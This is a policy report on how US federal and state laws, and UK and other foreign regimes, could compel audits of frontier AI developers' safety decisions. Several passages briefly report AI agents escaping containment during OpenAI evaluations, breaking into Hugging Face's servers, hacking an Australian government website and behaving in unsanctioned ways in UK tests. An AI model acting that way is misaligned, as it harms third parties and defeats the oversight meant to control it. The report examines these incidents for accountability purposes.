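Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. Just Security notes that the department had often sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

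Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including those working for Anthropic in the United States. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence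 services, but it found no precedent for applying Section 744.22(b) to every foreign person regardless of country.

The department also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing law didn't cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a Fable user sees only the model's answers, never its weights or source code. The department could reply that a rival can train its own model on those answers. The article calls this reply weak because the department's rules don't treat the mere possibility of extracting a technology as a release of it.

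Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the order's legal basis at least plausible on its face and thought it strongest for the model weights themselves. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department withdrew it a week later, which made the suit largely moot.

If the legal theory holds, the department's powers extend to a model that has never left the company. Foreign researchers at OpenAI would presumably have needed a licence to work on its research model if the department had sent OpenAI a similar letter. The EU's powers are weaker here because they depend largely on a model reaching the market. But a licence requirement is a crude way to make a company test more safely. As Rozenshtein warns, it could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

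### How the episode ended

Lutnick allowed a group of trusted partners to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

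Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic promised in return to find and report security risks, work with officials on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious use of these two models. The department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic breaks its promises or circumstances change. Anthropic also offered to let officials test its most advanced models and their safeguards before a broad release.

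This is a lot of access to obtain in 18 days, but none of the published commitments gives officials the records of how Anthropic decided on 9 June that Fable was safe to release. The government made Anthropic change its safeguards without having to establish whether that decision was reasonable.

### Licensing without published standards

The administration argued that the threat was urgent and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks called the export controls a reluctant last resort. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the government would never have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. An official said that no other model then posed the same threat, but that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration.

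OpenAI was soon in that position. On 26 June, it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank argues that if the government punishes companies for not complying with its requests, a programme is voluntary in name only. Lutnick's own words support that description. He said that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

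Approving releases did not give the government control over testing. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, the day before officials cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. By 11 July, a GPT-5.6 model and the research model were running code on Hugging Face's servers. Officials had spent the previous weeks considering who should be allowed to use GPT-5.6, and the June framework gave them no right to ask how OpenAI was testing it.

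The most damaging criticism is that companies don't know what they must do to get approval. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer who considers the underlying security concerns legitimate, argues that the administration itself did not know which standards would satisfy it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) similarly argues that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

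Unpublished standards also leave room for favouritism. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate Pentagon blacklisting, and the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the export controls. That doesn't prove officials acted out of spite, and the Center for American Progress allows that the action may have been legitimate. But an auditor has no published rule for checking either Anthropic's decision to release Fable or the government's decision to stop it.

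Kessler defended the informal approach in July. When a Republican member asked whether Congress should look harder at the bureau's policies, Kessler answered that more regulation didn't necessarily mean more national security. This is a fair defence of acting quickly in an emergency, but it doesn't explain why officials couldn't publish their standards and reasons afterwards.

### Demands from the Federal Trade Commission

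The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against unfair or deceptive business practices. It can send a company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that requires documents, written answers or sworn testimony. The FTC doesn't have to prove a violation first. A company can ask the commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

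The FTC has used this power on OpenAI. In July 2023, it sent the company a 20-page demand about how OpenAI handled the risks of its models and about a March 2023 security incident involving payment information, according to OODA Loop's *The FTC is investigating whether ChatGPT harms consumers* (2023).

The current investigation is closer to the Hugging Face case. The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had not said whether it had found any violation, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). About two weeks later, it sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, which relies on an unnamed source, reports that the demands seek documents on safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing,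 and that the FTC also plans to take testimony from top executives.

Witnesses in an FTC investigation testify to the FTC, and Congress issues its own subpoenas. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* therefore seems mistaken when it suggests that the commission could make the companies testify before Congress.

The FTC has the federal powers closest to what an auditor needs. Its staff could obtain OpenAI's messages about the restart on 7 July and then question the person who approved it. The European Commission can't question such a person when it investigates a model. But the FTC must connect its questions to consumers, and the main victim of the break-in was another company. The simplest way to make that connection would be to examine OpenAI's public statements. If OpenAI had told customers that it tested its models safely, the FTC could ask whether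 OpenAI's staff knew otherwise. The investigation would then focus on whether OpenAI misled people, so the FTC might not criticize a reckless decision that the company had never made claims about.

An FTC case could still lead to regular audits. The commission's settlements with Google in 2011 and Facebook in 2012 required each company to get an independent assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. A settlement with a frontier developer could require similar assessments of its safety decisions. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek penalties from a company that breaks a settlement order.

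### Subpoenas from Congress

Congressional committees can subpoena documents and testimony on any subject on which Congress could pass a law, including frontier AI. A committee can do this before any release or incident, and whether or not the company has enough revenue or computing power to come under a particular statute. It could call the person who approved OpenAI's restart, put that person under oath and publish the answers.

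If a witness defies a subpoena, the House or Senate can vote to hold the witness in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department for prosecution. The department answers to the president, so a company on good terms with the White House may face little risk of being charged. Congress can also sue to enforce the subpoena, but the committee may lose interest in the subject before the case ends.

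Members of Congress have mostly used gentler methods on the June episode. Six days after the order, Rep. Liccardo wrote to Lutnick with questions about it (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026), and several senators later wrote to the administration about the secret testing framework. Officials don't have to answer such letters. Kessler had to face questions in person at the July hearing, but he declined to confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the order.

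A committee's interest also depends on which party controls it and what its members hope to achieve. Hearings are good for establishing who knew what, but poor for judging whether a containment system was adequate, unless the committee's staff have done the technical work beforehand.

### Securities disclosure

Anthropic's shares are now publicly traded, so the company must report regularly to investors on its business and risks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can question these reports. If it opens a formal investigation, its staff can subpoena documents and testimony.

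Federal securities rules protect investors, so they cover a safety decision only when it is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If Anthropic told investors that it had followed its Responsible Scaling Policy when its managers knew it hadn't, the SEC could demand the internal records behind the claim. But as with California's duties on safety frameworks, a company that honestly described weak testing would face little risk of enforcement.

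Listed companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule covers incidents on a company's own systems, so it would fit Hugging Face's position in July better than OpenAI's. But neither company was listed then, so neither had to file such reports. The ban on defrauding investors, however, also applies to private sales of shares.

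### Surveys under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president collect information from companies about industries that matter to national defence. The Commerce Department uses it for mandatory industrial surveys. The act allows officials to inspect records and take sworn testimony, and anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, though its managers might take the threat of prison seriously. Before using these powers, officials must define the purpose of the inquiry and confirm that no other agency can supply adequate data.

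President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report on any general model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and share the results of safety tests. The requirement applied to training, so it would also have covered a large model that a company never meant to release. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule requiring regular reports.

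A future president could revive the reports without a new law if the relevant parts of the act, which Congress must renew periodically, are in force. The government could use a survey to ask every large developer which internal models it was testing and how it contained them. A survey would be less suited to finding out why a manager restarted a particular evaluation, because the act's purpose is to measure what industry can do for national defence.

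### The September accord and its deadlines

Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX-owned xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks in the two-page text. Companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outsider assess it, and have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this.

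The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| What each company has agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to keep watch on model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
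| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The controls are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If OpenAI's auditor sees how the company contains its tests, the audit could be the first outside check on the kind of decision that led to the break-in. But there is no deadline for finishing an audit, and the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. The published terms don't entitle any public body to see the results. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a very narrow audit.

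The accord contains no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that ignored it might worry more about export controls. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the June order, and companies could reasonably expect the bureau to treat the accord the same way. Anthropic has the most reason to worry, because the Commerce Department has already said that it may bring back the controls.

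*Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary* argues that a broken promise might also count as deception, citing the pledges that seven companies made at the White House in 2023. Company officials affirmed the pledges in public, so the FTC could challenge them if they proved false or misleading to consumers, and states could do the same under their own, almost identical laws.

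The argument works better for some parts of the accord than for others. A company that misses a deadline hasn't necessarily deceived anyone, because it may have intended to meet the deadline when it made the promise. The promise to hold a board meeting is weaker still, since the companies only "aim" to do so. The FTC would have a much better case against a company that told customers an independent auditor was monitoring its models while keeping the auditor from the relevant records. The FTC would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers, which would probably be easier with businesses that buy AI services than with people who use a free chatbot.

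The FTC might be reluctant to bring such a case because its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helped arrange the promises it would be enforcing. He is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the deadlines with the companies. State attorneys general have no such tie, and eight of them sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in the same week that the FTC sent its demands.

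## Using the California, New York and Illinois laws

In California, New York and Illinois, attorneys general also enforce laws written specifically for frontier developers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three. Each law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. None expressly lets officials inspect the records behind those documents.

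The three texts are California's SB 53, which the legal database AGORA reproduces; New York's *A. 9449*, which amended the state's RAISE Act; and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). They differ mainly in who receives the documents, how quickly, and whether an outsider checks them.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible body | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
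| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
| Documents the state receives | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | The same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | The same, plus a yearly disclosure statement and a redacted audit report |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
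| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, a developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The penalties in the table apply only to large developers. Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million must also report incidents, but none of the laws sets a penalty for failing to do so. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, while the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3%.

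Only California's law was in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

### One summary's path through California

OpenAI's safety framework must describe how the company assesses the risk of using its research model internally, including how it handles the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight. But the law covers only "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that a model might break into another company's servers without causing harm close to either threshold.

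OpenAI then has to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" it has made. The law doesn't set a minimum number of assessments, so a company that promises fewer in its framework can send fewer summaries. If a company promises one every quarter and skips one, it violates the law by breaking its own framework.

The company can replace the three-monthly schedule with another reasonable one by telling the office in writing, without needing its approval. In New York, the company must request a different schedule and get the office's agreement.

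If a summary seems to lack detail, the Californian office can ask for more, but the company can decline. The law doesn't let the office demand the full assessment, question the people who wrote it or visit the company. The office also can't use SB 53 to make rules about what a summary must contain, because the act only lets it make rules about accepting federal incident-reporting requirements in place of the state's own. But the office does design the system for submitting summaries, so it could at least build a form with specific questions, such as whether any model got unauthorised internet access during the quarter, which would make omissions easier to notice than in a page of prose.

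The office's other option is to persuade the attorney general to act. A large developer can be liable for failing to send a "compliant document". But the law doesn't define a compliant summary, so the attorney general would have to argue that a few vague sentences don't comply. The case would be easier if the summary were misleading, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

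### What the attorney general can add

California's attorney general can gather evidence without relying on SB 53. Sections 11180 and 11181 of the state's Government Code let the heads of state departments, including the attorney general as head of the Department of Justice, investigate matters within their jurisdiction and subpoena documents and witnesses. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court accepted that an investigation can begin on suspicion alone, or just to make sure nobody is breaking the law. A subpoena must be specific enough and relevant to the investigation. If a company refuses, the attorney general can ask a court to order it to comply. SB 53 leaves open whether the Office of Emergency Services counts as a department with the same power.

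The attorney general could probably obtain the 27 June alert and the messages about restarting OpenAI's evaluations on 7 July, and could question the person who approved the restart.

This fills much of the gap in access, but it doesn't give the attorney general a standard for judging the decision. If OpenAI's framework had no rule about restarting an evaluation after a model escaped, the restart couldn't have violated the framework.

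The attorney general also has to know there is something to look for. SB 53 helps by protecting employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general or a federal authority. It protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover reports to the Office of Emergency Services, although California's older whistleblower law may. Illinois protects employees who report to either its emergency management agency or its attorney general.

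OpenAI is a special case because California's attorney general also supervises charities. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and when it restructured its business in October 2025, it made safety commitments to the attorney general. Those commitments give the attorney general another reason to ask how the company makes safety decisions.

### What New York's office may ask for

New York gave the job to a new office in the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York from January 2027. The statement must name the company's main owners and its contacts, and contain "all the information required by the office". Because everything on the list that follows concerns the company's identity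 and ownership, a court would probably not read that phrase as permission to ask about safety decisions, though an ambitious official might.

If a company files no statement or a false one, the office can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing. That comes to $365,000 over a year, a small sum for a large developer. For other violations, the office has to rely on the attorney general to sue.

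The New York office's power to make rules is more promising. Under the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), the office may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as information about what happened after a critical safety incident. The office could try to require a timeline, the name of whoever approved a restart and the evidence that person had. It might also extend the rule to near misses, since the list of examples isn't exhaustive. This would bring New York close to an audit without a new law. But the clause mentions only reporting and publication, so it would be a weak basis for inspecting a company's offices or interviewing its staff.

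Under New York's amended law, the department "assesses" large developers only by charging each of them a share of the office's costs. Government Technology's December 2025 report that the office would "assess" them could be mistaken for a description of an audit. Illinois charges developers in the same way as New York. California's law has no such fee, so the Office of Emergency Services has to find the money for experts elsewhere.

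### What New York gave up

New York's legislature passed a much stronger bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She signed it in December after agreeing on changes with its sponsor, then signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

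The amendments removed several provisions in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025):

- The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could have read a developer's safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them.
- Developers would have had to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and keep the records until five years after the model was withdrawn.
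- Developers could not have deployed a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries.
- The attorney general could have sought a court order to stop a violation, and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The first two would have helped an auditor most. Under the amended law, a developer can remove trade secrets and security details from the framework it publishes. It must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years, but the act gives officials no express right to read that version. The attorney general would have to use general investigative powers to get it. New York's Executive Law allows subpoenas in investigations of repeated fraud or illegality, so a single bad decision might not justify one.

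The bill originally required developers to hire outside auditors and send yearly reports to the attorney general. According to MultiState, lawmakers dropped these requirements before passing the bill, not in the 2026 amendments.

### The Illinois audit

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must have a third party audit them every year. For a company that becomes a large developer after that date, or shortly before it, the requirement starts 90 days after it qualifies.

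The developer chooses the auditor and pays for the work. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. But the state doesn't approve or license auditors, so a developer could pick the least demanding firm that meets these conditions. An auditor that wants to be rehired the next year also has a reason to be lenient.

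The Illinois audit covers the Act's section on safety frameworks, model reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements, but not the separate section on reporting incidents to the state. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the Act. The difference may be small in practice, since a framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the auditor checks whether the company followed its framework.

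Auditors are entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company published. The company may require auditors to read these materials on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect the company's secrets, but make it harder for auditors to compare documents or defend their findings if the company disputes them.

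In their report, the auditors must describe material departures from the requirements and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. That includes whether the company has given senior staff the authority to carry out its rules. If OpenAI had restarted its evaluations in July 2028 instead of July 2026, an auditor could have asked who had the authority to approve the restart and whether that person followed the framework. This is the closest any of the three laws comes to an audit of a safety decision. But the auditor would check OpenAI only against OpenAI's own rules, even if those rules were weak.

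The full report goes to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. If either asks for access to the report, the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, so the state can't use the audit clause to see the full report.

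The attorney general could try to subpoena the unredacted report in an investigation or a lawsuit, since the developer must keep a copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The company would reply that lawmakers deliberately gave the state only a redacted version. But the same act exempts "any unredacted version" held by the agency or the attorney general from public records requests, which suggests that lawmakers expected officials to have one sometimes. This supports the attorney general's argument, although an exemption from publication doesn't by itself create a right of access.

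The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill from May, offers a simpler solution. It would also require a yearly outside audit, but would let the state's new office and the attorney general inspect the unredacted report on request. From 2029, developers could use only auditors accredited by the office. The office could also bar an auditor's employees from working at a frontier developer for a period after they left the auditor. New York still had no audit requirement when Illinois passed its law in July, according to Latham & Watkins.

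### Who may share the reports

California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The sharing clause doesn't mention the internal-use summaries, and the law doesn't make clear whether anyone outside the Office of Emergency Services could have the "specific need to know" required to see them. The attorney general can sue over a bad summary but may not have seen it, and the officials who read the summaries can't sue.

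Illinois has a similar clause for sharing incident reports, and it also leaves out the internal-use summaries. Officials in both states must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before sharing anything.

New York's rules on sharing are looser. Its office may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and must consider sending them to the attorney general where appropriate. The clause isn't limited to bodies in New York, so from 2027 a federal testing institute may have a better chance of getting a developer's internal-use summaries from New York than from California, where many of the developers are based. The New York office could also share a summary to get technical help if its own staff couldn't interpret it.

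### The federal effort to displace state laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at replacing state AI laws with a single national policy. The administration planned to sue states and reduce their federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with a federal law or the Constitution. A conflict with federal law is hard to show while Congress has passed no law on frontier safety. A constitutional challenge might argue that one state is regulating business across the whole country. MultiState thinks New York has some protection against this argument because its law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

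The order has not stopped states from passing new laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order and its amendments in March, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July. According to the Springfield Business Journal, Pritzker said Congress and the president should have passed similar legislation but had been unwilling to. In November, California was still implementing SB 53 and proposing to go further. The threat to broadband money may matter more to a state still deciding whether to legislate.

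Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's SB 53, called it "absurd" for the administration to do nothing and tell states to do nothing too. He thinks the law would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

The state laws also leave room for federal rules. California and New York may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's if it is roughly as strict or stricter, though New York would still get a copy of each report. Illinois would treat a developer that met an approved federal standard as complying with the whole act, but only if the standard also required independent audits. In all three states, the federal standard can be a guidance document. A state could therefore make voluntary federal guidance enforceable, because a developer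 that chose to follow the guidance would break state law if it failed to meet it.

California's SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a frontier developer's contract with a federal body. If a defence contract barred a company from disclosing anything about a particular model, the company could argue that it no longer had to send California a summary of that model's risks. Officials should then ask to see the relevant clause, although the contract may be secret.

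### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

In August 2026, the month after the break-in, OpenAI asked California for a stricter SB 53, although Broadband Breakfast reported that OpenAI and similar companies had raised concerns about the original bill. A developer that already does more than the law requires can benefit when its competitors have to do the same. The request may still be sincere, but legislators should check whether the new duties would have exposed the decisions OpenAI made in June and July.

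In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI models and systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors and sets standards for their independence. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* does not mention any duty for frontier developers to commission an audit. The laws could make such a duty easier to add, because California would already have a register of auditors, which Illinois lacks.

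*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, recommended that California strengthen the organisations that test models and assess companies, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The report describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. SB 53 does let companies design their own practices, but the Office of Emergency Services has very little power to verify anything. If the office doubts a company's summary, it needs the company's cooperation or the attorney general's help.

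The report also illustrates how small the pool of experts is. One of its writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. California will need people like these to interpret what developers send it, and it will have to compete with the developers to hire them.

Eight days after the Carnegie report, Newsom's administration published its own recommendations for new legislation. According to Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026), they include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. The Governor of California presents them as steps towards mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

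California's Department of Technology must also recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. To change the definitions or adopt Newsom's standards, the legislature would have to pass a bill and a new governor would have to sign it, because Newsom leaves office in January.

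## Using the powers of the United Kingdom, Australia, South Korea and China

The British government employs some of the world's most experienced model testers, but no law gives them the right to test a model. Australia's government learned from an email that an OpenAI agent had hacked one of its websites, and it had no right to see the company's records. South Korea and China have given officials legal powers to inspect AI companies. South Korea's powers cover the safety of the largest models, but the fines are tiny. China's powers mainly concern the content that AI services provide to the public.

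### Testing by consent in the United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical specialists, according to a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). Developers let AISI test their models before release under voluntary agreements, so its staff can find out what a model is able to do and how easily someone could get round its safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

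The institute can't make a company hand over its models, its own test results, or the messages in which managers decided to release a model or restart an evaluation. At a summit in November 2023, developers agreed to testing before release, but a committee of MPs reported the next year that the institute had been unable to get some companies' models, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*.

AISI knows most about incidents that happen in its own tests, because it has the logs. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* mentions the institute's published account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Claude Mythos 5, which happened in one of those tests. The institute doesn't have the logs when a model escapes from a test at OpenAI, because only OpenAI holds them.

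### Seventeen days in the autumn

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first. IT Pro reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute could still test some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

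Later that month, news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. A US official said the aim was to secure American systems first. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI regained access after 17 days.

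It isn't clear how much access AISI regained. On 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Asked about access to frontier AI systems, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

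A British law requiring Anthropic to share Mythos 5.1 might not have helped in September. If the US Commerce Department had then demanded a licence for exporting it, as it did for two models in June, the company would have had to break one country's law or the other's. Such a law would have been more useful in 2024, when the MPs' report blamed the developers themselves.

### The gaps that MPs found

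*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report of 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in the UK's safeguards. Three would directly hinder an audit: officials have no statutory power to access models, no independent body is required to verify developers' safety claims, and there are too few controls on training, internal use and containment.

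Developers told the MPs that they wouldn't release an unsafe model. But companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives that can keep staff from raising concerns.

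OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face exposed the gap on internal use. OpenAI never meant to release its research model, so a British law that required testing before release wouldn't have covered it. The committee wants safeguards to apply while companies are still developing a system. It also wants developers to report near misses, which might have alerted officials that an OpenAI agent had got unauthorised internet access in late May, about six weeks before the break-in.

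To enforce all this, the committee recommends an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause risky training and testing or block a release. Keeping the two bodies separate may make developers franker with AISI, since its testers couldn't punish them. But the regulator would probably need AISI's experts to interpret the information it obtained, and developers might then assume that anything they told AISI would reach the regulator.

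The committee acknowledges that most of the developers are in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. The UK could still attach conditions to selling models in the UK, as the EU does for its own market. But the UK market is smaller, so developers would have less to lose by leaving it.

For now, the UK has the companies' assurances. OpenAI's representative told MPs that if AISI or the intelligence services warned that a model was dangerous, the company would investigate at once and could pause its training or cancel its release. Anthropic's representative promised to withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. Both warned that they can't always switch off a model that another company hosts. The larger weakness is that Anthropic would decide whether the evidence was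 convincing.

### What British regulators and MPs can compel

Some British bodies can already demand documents and question staff, but only within their own fields.

| | Ofcom | Information Commissioner | Commons select committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Illegal and harmful content on search engines and on services where users share material | Personal data | Whatever falls within the committee's remit |
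| Obtain documents | Yes | Yes | Yes, by formal order |
| Enter premises | Yes | Yes | No |
| Question people | Yes | Yes | Yes, by summons |
| Maximum fine | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None in practice |

Ofcom, the communications regulator, gets its powers from the Online Safety Act 2023. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into the social network X, after people used the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people and share them there. Ofcom asked, among other things, whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service, which comes close to auditing a safety decision. But Ofcom said it couldn't investigate how the separate Grok service had created illegal images, because of the way the Act treats chatbots. A hacking test inside OpenAI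 is even further from what the Act covers.

The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, has already examined a decision to launch an AI product. In October 2023, the commissioner issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap, which runs Snapchat, over its assessment of the privacy risks of its My AI chatbot. Snap did a more thorough assessment, and the commissioner closed the case in May 2024. The law required a written risk assessment, so officials had a document to examine and a standard to judge it by. To use the same powers to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, the commissioner would have to show that OpenAI had used personal data in a way that British law covers. That would be difficult because the agents reached so little customer content.

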